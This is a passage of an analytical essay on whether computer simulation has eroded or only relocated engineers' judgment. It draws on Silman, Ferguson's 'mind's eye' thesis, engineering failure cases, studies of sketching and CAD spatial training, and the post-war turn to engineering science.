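# Engineering judgment after computer simulation: eroded or relocated?

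## What engineering judgment is and what a simulation does

Engineering judgment is the ability to decide well where calculation does not settle the matter, and to recognise when a calculated answer cannot be right. Engineers use it to choose which loads a footbridge has to carry, to decide how far to trust a soil survey, and to work out whether the floor or the input is at fault when a computer model predicts that a floor will sag by two metres. Since the 1970s some historians and practising engineers have argued that designing by computer weakens this ability. Others reply that the computer has only changed what engineers need judgment for.

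Engineers use the term "engineering judgment" constantly but struggle to define it. In *Defining Engineering Judgment*, Clark, Dickerson and Toader (2025) put 14 conceptions from the literature to a panel of 16 academics and two people from industry, over three rounds of anonymous questionnaires. On a scale from 1 to 5, the panel rated decision making amid competing demands highest (4.88), followed by applying knowledge and experience (4.82) and picking out what matters and defining the right problem (4.59). Assessing whether a result is reasonable scored 4.35, and recognizing mistakes scored lower, though still at least 4. The resulting definition is broad enough to cover most of what an engineer does. The researchers undertook the study because they had looked for a tool to assess judgment in design work in 2021 and found none.

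The philosopher Michael Davis, quoted in Schmidt's *The Intellectual Virtue of Engineering* (2013), defines judgment more tightly, as the disposition "to act as competent members of the discipline act". For Davis, judgment is more than a stock of facts, and someone who knows everything engineers know but lacks judgment is a handy resource, much like a reference book. But this definition measures engineers against their peers, so if the whole profession got worse together, nobody's judgment would have declined by this definition. An argument about decline therefore needs a standard outside the profession, and the obvious one is whether engineers catch the mistakes that make structures collapse.

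### Gross errors

A gross error is a mistake large enough to make a design unsafe or useless, not a small numerical inaccuracy. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* lists typical cases: kilograms read as newtons (an error of about a factor of ten in the load), 20 mm reinforcing bars used in place of 40 mm ones (a quarter of the steel), a soft layer of ground that the survey missed, and a bug in a computer program.

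The chapter's worked example shows why such mistakes differ in kind from ordinary variation. A steel member has an average strength of 380 newtons per square millimetre, and its load produces an average stress of 230. The standard deviations are 25 and 43. The margin between strength and stress therefore averages 150, with a standard deviation of √(25² + 43²), or about 50. The member fails if the margin drops below zero, which is three standard deviations below the average and has a probability of about 1.3 in 1,000. If the builder mistakenly uses a lower grade of steel with an average strength of 280, the average margin falls to 50, or one standard deviation, and the probability of failure rises to about one in six. The numbers are arbitrary, as the chapter states, but the weaker steel's strength comes from a different distribution, which the designer's calculation did not include.

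Safety factors do not solve this. Designers increase the loads and reduce the strengths in their calculations to cover ordinary variation. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (1987) pointed out that the probability-based methods then coming into use did not account for errors, even though errors cause most failures. The draft code from CEN, the European standards body, *Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), has a separate term, "gross human error", for an error that comes from ignorance or oversight and fundamentally changes a structure's behavior or reliability.

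Ren (2024), in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, reports that many studies blame human error for 60 to 90% of structural failures. Those figures deserve some suspicion because, as Ren also observes, people design and build everything, so an investigator who wants to blame a person can always find one. Narrower findings are more useful. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* cites a study of 120 building failures in which inexperience lay behind more than 60% of the cases, and a poor grasp of the relevant design concepts was the major cause in about half. Ren cites another analysis in which wrongly defined loads were the dominant error, at 61%. Loads are inputs to a calculation, so exact arithmetic cannot correct a wrong one.

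### From the slide rule to the mesh

For most of the profession's history, engineers calculated with pencil, paper and slide rule. STRUCTURE, a magazine for structural engineers, dates the end of the slide rule to the 1960s and 1970s, when handheld calculators replaced it. In *Structural Design and Thinking in Approximations* (2018), the structural engineer Robert Silman explains that a slide rule multiplies and divides but leaves the decimal point to the user, so the answer might be 10, 100 or 1,000. He recalls that engineers of his generation therefore estimated the result before using one.

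Continuous structures were harder. For a beam on two supports, the balance of forces alone fixes how much each support carries. With a third support, the shares also depend on how the beam bends, and the engineer has to solve simultaneous equations. Silman writes that solving them became a lifetime's chore beyond four or five unknowns. Some engineers worked graphically, drawing forces to scale as lines and measuring the answer off the paper. From 1930 many used Hardy Cross's moment distribution. The engineer imagines every joint locked and works out the bending in each member, then releases one joint and lets it turn until the members meeting there balance. The engineer passes part of the correction to the neighbouring joints and repeats this joint by joint until the corrections are negligible. Silman filled pages with this for irregular concrete floors, until he could guess the reinforcement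 fairly accurately before he began calculating.

Finite element analysis solves the same kind of problem for almost any shape. The software divides the object into a mesh of small elements that meet at points called nodes. Within each element it assumes a simple pattern of movement, such as displacement changing at a constant rate from one node to the next, so each element behaves like a small spring of known stiffness. Forces have to balance at every node, which gives a large set of equations, K u = f, where f lists the loads on the nodes, u their unknown movements, and K the stiffness of the whole assembly. The computer solves for u, and the differences in movement between neighbouring nodes give the stresses. The method grew out of matrix calculations that aeronautical engineers developed after the Second World War, and it is now part of the commercial software that structural offices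 buy.

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) does for moving air and liquid what finite elements do for solids. The software divides the space that the fluid fills into cells. In each cell, the mass, momentum and (where heat matters) energy that flow in, minus what flows out, must equal the change inside. The equations are nonlinear because moving fluid carries its own momentum, so the solver starts with a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the values stop changing. The smallest turbulent eddies are usually far smaller than any practical cell, so most engineering calculations replace them with an approximate formula, called a turbulence model, which the user chooses.

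### One simulation, start to finish

The NPARC Alliance, a partnership around NASA's flow software, divides a simulation into twelve steps in its *CFD Analysis Process*. The seventh is "Perform the simulation", and a person does most of the others. Simulations of solids follow much the same order, so a steel footbridge will serve as the example.

The engineer first decides what to ask. Whether a bridge will break, how far it will sag and whether it will sway under a crowd are separate questions, and a model suited to one may be useless for another. NASA's *Flow Problem Formulation* also starts with the objectives and what the analyst already knows, then moves on to equations.

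The next step is idealization, which replaces the real object with a simpler one. The engineer may turn the girders into lines, leave out the handrails and treat a bolted joint as a perfect hinge, although real bolts resist turning a little. In an air inlet example from NASA's training material, the analysts left out several small parts, including the struts and a slot. Each added detail requires more grid points and a longer run, and NASA advises starting with a simple model and adding detail as the work proceeds.

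Next the engineer chooses the mesh. A mesh that is too coarse blurs the places where stress changes sharply. The Open University's *Introduction to finite element analysis* warns that too fine a mesh wastes time and sometimes makes the model impossible to solve.

The engineer then sets the material properties, the loads and the boundary conditions, which are what the model assumes at its edges, such as how the ground holds a bridge or how fast air enters a duct. Boundary conditions can change the result greatly. Under the same evenly spread load, a beam hinged at both ends sags five times as much in the middle as the same beam with its ends clamped rigid. The software will solve either version without reporting an error. Real supports fall somewhere between hinged and clamped, so the engineer has to decide how stiff to make them in the model.

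The computer now solves the equations, and the engineer reads the output, usually a coloured picture of stress or speed. Machine Design's *At square one with FEA* ends its list of steps by telling the engineer to modify the model and repeat until confident in it. That confidence should rest partly on verification, which checks that the software solved the chosen equations correctly, and validation, which checks against measurement that those equations describe reality well enough for the purpose. A simpler safeguard is to estimate the answer before running the simulation, as Silman had to do when he worked with a slide rule. West Virginia University's student tutorial, *Using SolidWorks for Finite Element Analysis*, makes a rough hand calculation of the expected stresses the first of its twelve steps. VentureWell's *CFD Workflow 1* asks students for both an intuitive and a numerical estimate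 before they run the flow model or trust it.

### What the two claims predict

The erosion claim is that engineers who design by simulation have or acquire less of the judgment needed to catch gross errors. Silman's account of reviewing drawings at his firm supports this claim. When he spotted a mistake, the young engineer would ask how he had seen it so quickly, and he would answer that he was trained to think of the approximate answer first. Hanson (2006), in *How Engineering Software Has Changed The Way We Work*, offers a mechanism. Before personal computers, which for him means before about 1990, an engineer had to understand every number to proceed. Now an engineer can generate a design that looks finished before anyone has thoroughly understood it. The loss would be serious if the historian Eugene Ferguson was right, in Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch*, that a successful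 new design always contains more judgment than certainty.

But Silman's story cannot separate the effect of how he learned from the effect of experience. He trained in the 1950s and was writing in 2018, so he had some fifty more years of practice than his junior staff. His further claim, that under the old methods no large-scale mistake could find its way into the work, is too strong. Ren describes a survey of 604 American structural and construction failures from 1975 to 1986, a period almost entirely within Hanson's old days. Errors made during construction were the largest cause, but errors in planning and design also contributed. Hand calculation therefore did not keep out all gross errors. It may have kept out more of them than software does, and the erosion claim depends on that comparison.

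A fair test of whether simulation has eroded judgment would give engineers the same computed results with gross errors planted among them. If it has, those who learned on software should miss more errors than those with equal years of practice who learned without it. If they catch as many, that would be strong evidence against erosion. Failure statistics are a weaker test because checking procedures, design codes and the structures themselves changed over the same decades.

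The relocation claim is that simulation moves the need for judgment to setting up models and interpreting results, without reducing it. People who teach simulation tend to assume this; the Open University counts designing and refining the mesh as "part of the skill". If the claim is right, competent people with the same drawings and software will reach different answers because of choices they made during set-up, and those with more relevant experience will get closer to the measured values. Set-up would be a procedure, and simulation would have removed the need for judgment there, if a beginner with a checklist and the default settings did as well as a specialist.

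It may also be inaccurate to say that judgment "moves" to framing the problem, because framing always required judgment. Hanson says that engineers of the old school worked out how forces would flow through a structure before they analysed it, and that this remains true today. In a 1958 passage quoted by STRUCTURE magazine, the Spanish engineer Eduardo Torroja wrote that calculation could only check and correct what the designer's intuition had proposed. Perhaps engineers no longer do the arithmetic but still frame the problem, with many more choices to make.

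### Needing, having and acquiring

The two sides often argue about different things because they don't distinguish whether a task needs judgment, whether an engineer currently has it, and whether engineers acquire it. Acquiring it depends on what engineers do in their early years at work. The relocation claim is about the need for judgment, while the erosion claim is about whether engineers have and acquire it. Proof that simulations are hard to set up well therefore doesn't refute the erosion claim, because a task can require a skill that nobody working on it has.

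Silman's own career shows how the claims fit together. In 2002 his firm completed its renovation of Fallingwater, Frank Lloyd Wright's 1937 house over a waterfall. To find the stresses in the sagging cantilevers, the engineers built a three-dimensional computer model and adjusted its stiffness values until the calculated sag of every cantilever matched the sag that had built up over 60 years. Silman says approximate methods would not have been precise enough for the repair. But the engineers had to decide which stiffnesses to adjust and which values were believable, since different combinations can often reproduce the same measurements. Silman had acquired a feel for concrete decades earlier by doing moment distribution by hand, and for him judgment relocated to these decisions about the model. A graduate who joined the firm that year needed the same judgment but had not done those hand calculations.

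Imagine an office where everyone over fifty learned by hand and everyone younger learned on software. The older engineers set up the difficult models and review all the drawings, and few gross errors get out. An observer correctly concludes that judgment has moved to these new tasks. Meanwhile, the younger engineers rarely get to catch errors themselves. Twenty years later, the reviewers have retired, the models are no easier to set up, and the people in charge never developed the skill. Judgment was both relocating and eroding throughout, but for most of that time the office's record would not have shown the erosion.

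Software could also help build intuition. Silman credits his own to repetition, and a junior engineer using software can change the depth of a beam fifty times in an afternoon and watch the result. But the software doesn't require them to guess the result first. Silman would restore that step by banning calculators, slide rules and computers for the first four weeks of a course on indeterminate structures. Students would sketch how the structure bends and estimate the values at the critical points to within 15%. STRUCTURE magazine recommends that new engineers learn hand calculation and rules of thumb for similar reasons. Neither provides measurements showing that the training works.

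The formal rules leave it to universities and employers to decide how people become experienced when software does the calculating. CEN's draft code assumes that "appropriately qualified and experienced personnel" make the design, and it refers readers to an annex on management measures for satisfying that assumption.

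## Drawing, looking and handling as the training of judgment

Silman traced his eye for mistakes to years of calculating by hand. The historian Eugene Ferguson thought that judgment came mainly from drawing machines and structures, walking around them and working with their materials. He had learned that way himself. *Eugene S. Ferguson*, David Hounshell's memorial for the Society for the History of Technology, describes a mechanical engineer who studied in Pittsburgh in the 1930s, when plant tours were part of the course. Ferguson later worked at DuPont's explosives plants, where his duties included mapping where debris and body parts had landed after an explosion. He became a historian afterwards and arrived at his theory in the 1970s while preparing an English edition of Agostino Ramelli's 1588 book of machine drawings.

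### Thinking in pictures

Ferguson published the argument in the journal *Science* in 1977 and expanded it in a 1992 book, *Engineering and the Mind's Eye*. It starts from the observation that science leaves most design decisions open. Ferguson (1977), in *The Mind's Eye*, gave the example of early motorcycles, whose designers could not use science to decide where to put the engine, battery, fuel tank and spark coil. The designer of a diesel engine likewise has to choose the shape of the combustion chamber and the position of the valves. Calculation can determine the thickness of a wall or the diameter of a pin, but only after someone has chosen the arrangement of parts. Ramelli spent eight large pages of his preface proving that all the mechanical arts rest on mathematics, but Ferguson found no sign that Ramelli used any to design his machines.

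Ferguson argued that engineers make these open decisions by picturing the object and changing the picture. Oliver Evans, who invented the automatic flour mill, went through the whole operation in his head while lying in bed. The canal engineer James Brindley would go to bed for up to three days over a hard problem and get up with a finished design that he had not drawn. The University of Houston's *Thinking in Pictures*, by the engineer John Lienhard, retells a story that makes the same point. When the physicist Richard Feynman was 12, he claimed that thinking is just talking to yourself, and a friend asked how he had described the shape of a crankshaft to himself.

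This is testimony from famous inventors, and it may not hold for everyone who designs things. When Francis Galton asked scientists in 1880 how they thought, most of them reported words and hardly any images. Ferguson answered that people who design objects certainly think in pictures, whatever scientists do, but he cited no survey of ordinary engineers.

Ferguson argues that engineers acquire these mental pictures through training and work. Part of his evidence is how long a good drawing stays in use. A hand-worked pump with two cylinders appears in an Italian manuscript of about 1475, and recognisable versions of it appear in printed books of 1607, 1739 and 1943. In an Invention & Technology article adapted from his 1992 book, he wrote that until the 1960s American engineering students acquired such pictures by drawing and redrawing, working in testing laboratories, foundries and metal shops,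 and visiting power plants and steel mills. After graduation they inspected accidents and equipment failures on site.

Ferguson argued that this stock of remembered things gives an engineer an intuitive sense of fitness, which makes a bad arrangement look wrong before anyone has calculated anything, and that the sense withers without the training. He believed that engineering schools were already dropping mechanical drawing in favour of analytical subjects, and that design courses might go next. If they did, he expected more of the "silly but costly errors" that he saw in the advanced systems of his day. The Metroliner, a new American passenger train with sophisticated controls, could not run in a snowstorm because a fan sucked snow into its electrical system. San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) suffered absurd random failures, which Ferguson blamed on systems engineers who had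 not pictured the ordinary things that can go wrong.

In 1977 he criticized the doctrine that every design problem is an exercise in numerical systems analysis, and he hardly mentioned the computer itself. He also predicted that technicians in engineering firms would keep the practical sense that graduates used to have but would have no authority to make the big decisions, while the systems engineers in charge would not know what they had lost. By 1992 he was criticizing computers too, arguing that a commercial program contains many assumptions that its users cannot easily detect.

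### The compressor and the valve

Ferguson's best case for the prediction is the refrigerators General Electric began selling in 1986, which had rotary compressors in place of the piston type the company had used since the 1920s. Managers expected the new type to be much cheaper to build, and it was already common in air conditioners. In an air conditioner, a stream of air cools the compressor and its oil, but a refrigerator has no such stream, and the designers did not provide one. They had little experience with rotary compressors and turned down a consultant's suggestion of a joint venture with a Japanese firm that had plenty.

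General Electric planned to test the first compressors for the equivalent of a refrigerator's lifetime and then cut the tests short. A technician who had worked in the laboratory for thirty years reported that no compressor had failed but that "they didn't look right, either". Heat had discoloured some parts, bearing surfaces looked worn, and there was a black, oily crust. His superiors discounted the warning. The company eventually replaced more than a million compressors, at a cost of about $450 million.

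The other famous case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant out of the reactor for more than two hours while an indicator on the control panel showed that it was shut. The valve opened when current flowed through a magnetic coil, and a spring was supposed to close it when the current stopped. The panel's designer assumed that the spring would always work, so he connected the indicator to the current instead of the valve. The operators reasonably assumed that it showed the valve's position. Ferguson thought that a checker with experience of sticky valves might have questioned this design.

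Ferguson was right that neither failure came from bad arithmetic. By his account, neither came from a simulation either, so they are weak evidence that designing by computer erodes judgment. In the compressor case, judgment was even at work, since a person with the trained eye that Ferguson prized looked at parts from a physical test and saw the trouble coming, but the company overruled him. That fits the 1977 prediction about ability without authority very well, but more drawing classes would not have solved that problem. A better remedy is one that Ferguson borrowed from the British structural engineer Alfred Pugsley. Pugsley wanted the chief engineer of any pioneering project to have a "sparring partner", a senior colleague with the same information, time to study it and enough standing that the chief could not ignore the advice.

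The valve case depends on knowing that valves stick. Someone who has worked in a plant probably knows this, and so does someone who has read a list of past valve failures. For this case, the list would do as well as a visual memory.

Two of the cases in the magazine article come closer to simulation. One is the roof of the Hartford Civic Center, which collapsed under snow in 1978, a case Ferguson took from the civil engineer Henry Petroski. The other is the Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990. Its solar panels swayed as the supports expanded and contracted on each passage through the Earth's shadow. The designers had not foreseen this, and the program meant to steady the spacecraft made the shaking worse. The engineers had put too simple a version of the telescope into a computer, and somebody with a vivid sense of how metal behaves in sun and shade might have caught the mistake. Ferguson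 also blamed Hubble's blurred images on a failure to imagine realistic conditions, which is harder to accept because the blurring came from an error in grinding the mirror.

### What a folder of failures can prove

Ferguson wrote in 1992 that his folder of newspaper stories about failures was getting fatter, but this does not show that engineers with the new education make more gross errors. Newspapers do not report the designs that work, and he did not know how many designs each generation had produced or how many had gone wrong.

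Ferguson's dates also pose a problem for his argument. If students drew, cast metal and toured steel mills until the 1960s, most senior engineers on projects already running by the mid-1970s had received the training he recommended. Those projects include the Metroliner, BART and probably the control panel at Three Mile Island. Ferguson could answer that engineers who once knew better had come to rely on systems analysis. In that case the problem was how organisations ran design work, and restoring the old courses would not have been enough.

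He also included older failures, which weaken his argument. The railway bridge at Quebec collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 74 workmen. Its designers had applied the rules for ordinary columns to much larger, untried ones. The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge fell in 1940. Over the previous decade, leading engineers had followed O. H. Ammann in leaving out the stiffening trusses that earlier builders thought necessary against wind. All these engineers had trained in the era of drawing boards and shop work. An engineer's sense of fitness comes from things he or she has seen, so it is least reliable when a structure is new in size or kind. At Tacoma it may have done harm, because engineers had come to think a slender deck looked right.

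The radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, which engineers designed without computerized stress analysis, collapsed in 1988, 26 years after its construction. An independent panel concluded that one overstressed steel plate had broken and that such an analysis would have identified the weak points. Ferguson mentioned this only to mock the panel's confidence, and he had a point, since computer-designed structures also collapse. But if the panel was right, the old methods missed a gross error that a simulation would have caught, and an honest count would have to include such errors.

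### Knowing more than one can say

Ferguson doubted that a textbook or a program could contain the knowledge involved in judgment. He drew on the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) argued that people know more than they can tell. Polanyi's standard example is that we can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge, and Ferguson held that designers use a great deal of it. He added that metallurgists, chemical engineers and ceramic engineers also know more about their materials than they can describe.

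The case of the General Electric technician shows that the limit is not sharp. He began with a tacit judgment that the parts looked wrong, but he could then point to the discolouration, the wear and the crust. Anyone could put those signs on an inspection sheet, but the sheet cannot include a sign that nobody has thought to list.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to history, gave a broader account in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He sorted designers' knowledge into six kinds, including theoretical tools, measured data, and practical considerations that engineers mostly learn on the job. In one of his cases, tacit knowledge became explicit. After the First World War, American pilots could tell whether an aircraft handled well, but designers had no specification to aim for. Over some 25 years, test pilots and engineers worked out what the pilots were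 feeling and turned it into quantities, such as how much harder a pilot has to pull on the stick for each extra unit of acceleration in a manoeuvre. Designers who had never flown could then design for good handling.

This is awkward for Ferguson, because a specification can go into a computer program, and what was once a matter of feel becomes a number to check. It doesn't refute him, though, because the engineers needed pilots who already had the feel to find out which numbers mattered. A profession that stopped producing such people could keep using its old specifications but would struggle to write new ones.

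### Whether sketching helps an engineer reason

Historians can show that engineers drew, but it takes experiments to show whether drawing improved their thinking. The closest look at engineers drawing is a small study, *The Importance of Drawing in the Mechanical Design Process* (Ullman, Wood and Craig, 1990). It used video of five mechanical engineers who each spent six to ten hours on a realistic problem, thinking aloud as they worked. Two designed a holder for three small batteries inside a computer, and three designed a machine to dip each side of an aluminium plate into a chemical bath. The researchers examined 174 minutes of the recordings and classified all 363 marks the engineers made on paper.

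Drawings made up 72% of the marks, dimensions 14%, text 9% and calculations 5%. While the engineers were working out a concept, every drawing was a freehand sketch, which took about eight seconds on average. Ullman and colleagues explain this by the limits of short-term memory, which holds only about seven items at once, while a sketch keeps the rest in view. In support, 39% of the marks repeated something that the engineers had already drawn or that the problem had given them.

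One episode shows how this can catch an error. A designer copied her battery contact from an earlier sketch onto a drawing that now included a wall of the holder, and saw that the two would collide. She had not noticed the conflict when picturing the parts. She scribbled out part of the contact and angled it upwards. Such repairs made up only 15 of the 363 marks.

The study had no engineers working without paper or on a computer, so it could not measure how much the sketching helped. The researchers tried to support statistically their claim that drawing is a necessary extension of the imagination, but they admit that their data were not good enough. They also suspected that the menus of 1990 drafting software would be too slow for a thought lasting eight seconds, but this was a guess, and software has changed since then.

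Ullman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Waldron and Waldron that bears on Ferguson's idea of a stocked memory. People looked briefly at an assembly drawing, then tried to reproduce it. Undergraduates remembered line segments, graduate students remembered objects such as gears, and practising engineers remembered working components made up of many parts. Experienced engineers see more in a drawing, but the experiment does not show whether they learned to do so by drawing, by building things or by spending longer in the job.

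Later results on sketching are mixed. *Insights into Designers' Sketching* reports that students with better spatial and sketching skills in their first semester said they sketched more often in their final-year design course. This does not show whether their designs were better. In a master's project at Purdue University, *The effect of supplemental pictorial freehand sketches*, students looked at real objects and modelled a matching part on the computer. Sketching made no significant difference to how they built the model, but their scores on a test of visual ability did.

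### Whether a screen can train the eye

*Spatial Abilities and their Relationship to Computer Aided Design Instruction* (Sorby, 1999) compared courses at Michigan Technological University and concluded that working with solid models in computer-aided design (CAD) improves spatial skills less than sketching and hand drawing do. This counts against an obvious reply to Ferguson, that CAD also trains the mind's eye because students build a solid object on the screen, turn it around and cut it open. Researchers test these skills with standard puzzles in which people have to recognise an object after a rotation or identify the shape that a cut would expose. The gains from the start to the end of three of the courses, in percentage points, were as follows.

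| Course | Students | Mental rotation test | Mental cutting test | Purdue rotation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering graphics, mainly by hand | 36 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| First CAD course | 62 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Second CAD course | 88 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.7 |

Fourteen students had taken both the graphics course and the first CAD course. Without them, the gap on the mental rotation test widened to 14.8 points against 7.8. But nobody assigned students at random to these existing courses. Students with earlier drafting experience could skip the graphics course, which left it with weaker students who had more room to improve. The table also gives the reply some support, since students in the first CAD course improved on all three tests.

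Sorby also asked about 100 students how hard they found each assignment in a later CAD course. Those who scored well on the mental cutting test found the solid-modelling work easier, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.39. Even the strongest of these accounts for only about 15% of the variation between students, but the finding agrees with the Purdue result that visual skill still helps people who work on a computer.

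*The Impact of Freehand Sketch Training on Engineering Students' Communication* (Delson, Qi and Van Den Einde, 2023) compared two sections of a design class at the University of California, San Diego. One section of 85 students did six sketching assignments on paper, while another of 73 did 146 assignments in software that graded freehand sketches automatically. Both sections also learned CAD, used hand tools and completed a design project. Scores on the Purdue rotation test rose by only 1% in the first section, despite the work with CAD and hand tools, and by 10% in the second. Working on a computer therefore doesn't prevent improvement when students produce the drawings themselves. However, the second section also had far more practice and feedback, which may matter more than sketching itself. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result, as Delson co-founded a company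 that sells sketch-training software and Van Den Einde is its president.

The strongest recent result for CAD comes from a Spanish study, *Integrating CAD and Orthographic Projection in Descriptive Geometry Education* (Gutiérrez de Ravé, Gutiérrez de Ravé and Jiménez-Hornero, 2025). It randomly assigned 90 engineering students to study descriptive geometry, which uses flat views to solve three-dimensional problems, either by hand drawing or with AutoCAD. The CAD group did much better on every criterion, including spatial reasoning. However, each group used its own method to solve the geometry exercises in the final test. To find the true length of a sloping line, a student drawing by hand has to construct extra views, while a student with CAD can reorient the coordinate system. The test therefore compared students with a tool against students without it, and did not show what either group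 could picture without a computer. Gutiérrez de Ravé and colleagues also taught both groups and graded the work, and the CAD method was their own.

*Development of a fast remedial course to improve the spatial abilities* describes a less ambitious pilot, which tested only whether CAD practice can help at all. Civil engineering students at the University of La Laguna spent 12 hours over three weeks modelling objects in Google SketchUp, and their spatial abilities improved measurably. This fits the wider research. *Spatial anxiety mediates the sex difference in adult mental rotation test performance* summarises an analysis by Uttal and colleagues of 217 training studies, which found that spatial skills improve with many kinds of practice, that the gains last and that they carry over to other spatial skills. *Is Early Spatial Skills Training Effective?* gives the average effect as 0.47 standard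 deviations, which would put a typical trained person ahead of about two thirds of untrained ones. Ferguson was probably wrong if he thought that only hand drawing and workshop practice could train the eye.

But a rotation puzzle has one right answer, while engineers need judgment for questions that calculation does not settle. Even the benefit of spatial skill to mathematics is uncertain. *The Connection Between Spatial and Mathematical Ability Across Development* describes the evidence as mixed, and in one programme that raised students' science and mathematics grades, the effect had diminished after six months. Rotating a block is surely further removed from noticing that a bridge support is in the wrong place. Sorby, Delson and colleagues, and Gutiérrez de Ravé and colleagues did not test whether students could find an error planted in a design.

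They also did not test plant visits, foundries or the study of broken machines, which Ferguson valued as much as drawing. The compressor example suggests why these might matter separately from drawing. A CAD model of the compressor would have shown the right shape from every angle but no burnt oil. A thermal simulation would have predicted the overheating only if someone had remembered that a refrigerator has no stream of cooling air.

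## The engineering schools' turn to science before the computer

Ferguson blamed the loss of judgment on both research funding and computer programs, without separating their effects. In his Invention & Technology article he wrote that working knowledge of materials disappeared from the engineering schools once the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense were offering apparently unlimited money for research. In the preceding paragraph he wrote that the fast, precise answers of computer programs let students and teachers believe every technical problem was readily solvable. He dated the old education to "until the 1960s" and the new one to the 1980s, which leaves room for both changes. But most of the shift toward funded research happened between 1945 and 1965, when students still calculated with slide rules. If judgment was already weakening then, simulation cannot be the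 only cause.

### The practical schools and their critics

The historian Bruce Seely describes the older system in *European Contributions to American Engineering Education* (1999). In the late nineteenth century every engineering student, even in electrical engineering, learned to draw and to survey land. Some classes rode steam locomotives to measure their efficiency. At Worcester Polytechnic Institute, students worked in a shop alongside real machinists. Schools expected their professors to have practised as engineers and left them little time for research.

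Ferguson regretted the passing of this education, but some people who saw it firsthand thought poorly of it. Palmer Ricketts, president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, complained in 1893 that it gave students "a smattering of so called practical knowledge" and produced surveyors and mechanics instead of engineers. Stephen Timoshenko, a Russian specialist in the strength of materials, began teaching young engineers at the Westinghouse company in the early 1920s. Most of them had never tested a material and measured how it stretched, and nobody had taught them the newer methods for the beams with extra supports that later took up so much of Silman's time. When Timoshenko moved to the University of Michigan in 1927, he found students who knew nothing about the properties of building materials or about fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated loads.

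Timoshenko made his career teaching theory, so he had reason to fault the old courses. But part of his complaint was that students had too little contact with materials, which Ferguson said those courses provided. The standard from which engineering judgment supposedly declined was therefore uneven at best.

Timoshenko and other Europeans began to change engineering teaching. He ran a summer school in mechanics for American professors from 1929 and wrote textbooks that spread his approach. Theodore von Kármán, a Hungarian, brought the mathematical analysis of airflow to the California Institute of Technology. Harald Westergaard, a Dane at the University of Illinois, worked out how road slabs behave under load and later calculated the stresses in large dams. But most schools changed slowly. National reviews in 1918 and the 1920s had also recommended more science, but their sponsors had no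 power to make schools comply.

### War, federal money and the Grinter Report

During the Second World War, physicists held many of the crucial posts in the atomic bomb and radar projects, and they got most of the credit afterwards. Seely attributes the engineers' reaction to "physics envy". Frederick Terman at Stanford was determined that engineers would not come second again, and he rebuilt the curriculum around mathematics and science.

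Federal money made this possible on a large scale. The Office of Naval Research and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for university research first, and every branch of the military followed. Officials feared that the next war would leave no time to catch up, so they supported fundamental work as well as weapons. The money also changed who taught engineering. Universities came to expect a doctorate of engineering professors, and many of the new ones had never worked in a company, so they were poorly placed to show students what goes wrong in a plant.

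At first the schools reserved the new education for their best students. Illinois created a degree in engineering physics in the early 1940s, and Cornell and Stanford started programmes in engineering science in 1946. Engineering science applies physics to the kinds of things engineers build, without being tied to a particular product. A course on heat transfer, for example, teaches equations that apply to a boiler, a car radiator and the core of a reactor, whereas a course on steam boilers covers only boilers.

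The Grinter Report of 1955 extended this to all engineering students. In 1951 Solomon Hollister, Cornell's dean of engineering, was both president of the American Society for Engineering Education and chair of the education committee of the council that accredited engineering degrees. He requested a national review in one role and agreed to it in the other. Linton Grinter, graduate dean at the University of Florida, led the committee. It recommended more mathematics and basic science, followed by a common core of six engineering sciences: the mechanics of solids, the mechanics of fluids, thermodynamics, the transfer of heat and matter, electrical theory, and the properties of materials. The committee reasoned that fundamentals would prepare engineers for fast-changing technology better than courses in specific areas of engineering and design.

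The accrediting council cited the review when it set uniform requirements for a four-year degree. The last row of the table shows what remained of the degree after those requirements.

| Part of the degree | Time | Share of four years |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and basic science | 1 year | 25% |
| Engineering science | 1 year | 25% |
| Engineering analysis, design and systems | half a year | 12.5% |
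| Humanities and social sciences | half a year to 1 year | 12.5–25% |
| Everything else | half a year to 1 year | 12.5–25% |

Machine drawing, surveying and shop work now had to share the hours in the last row with every specialist subject, from highways to steam power. It is hard to say how many hours they lost, because until then accreditors had relied mainly on qualitative guidelines and set no comparable quotas. In 1960 Purdue University abolished the summer surveying camp that its civil engineers had attended since 1914, and by the mid-1960s schools across the country had adopted engineering science curricula. According to Ferguson, schools also dropped shop practice and plant visits.

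The Grinter committee did not intend all of this. Robinson and Faulkner (2025) defend the Grinter Report, arguing that it set out principles, not a fixed curriculum, and stressed the personal needs of students and teachers. The committee also wanted graduates to communicate well in drawings, speech and writing. This defence is fair to the committee, but schools had to satisfy the accreditors, who turned the principles into years of coursework.

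In *The other re-engineering of engineering education, 1900-1965*, Seely (1999) notes that schools altered the reformers' original vision as they carried it out. Hollister and Eric Walker, the dean of engineering and later president of Penn State University, had promoted engineering science in the late 1940s, but by the 1960s both were unhappy that it had drifted away from real design problems and from industry. Walker's successor as dean was among those who protested that students were learning everything but how to be engineers. These complaints do not measure judgment, but their date matters because the students they describe had not learned to design by simulation.

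### What theory can do that experience cannot

The case for engineering science starts from the fact that experience comes from things people have already built. Seely argues that engineers could not have pursued jet propulsion, rockets or nuclear power by the older practical methods. John Jervis had already complained in 1830 that even eminent American engineers had never looked into the principles of their work or asked whether it would apply in other situations. Jervis himself had learned engineering on the Erie Canal, starting as an axeman, and later designed the aqueduct that supplied New York City.

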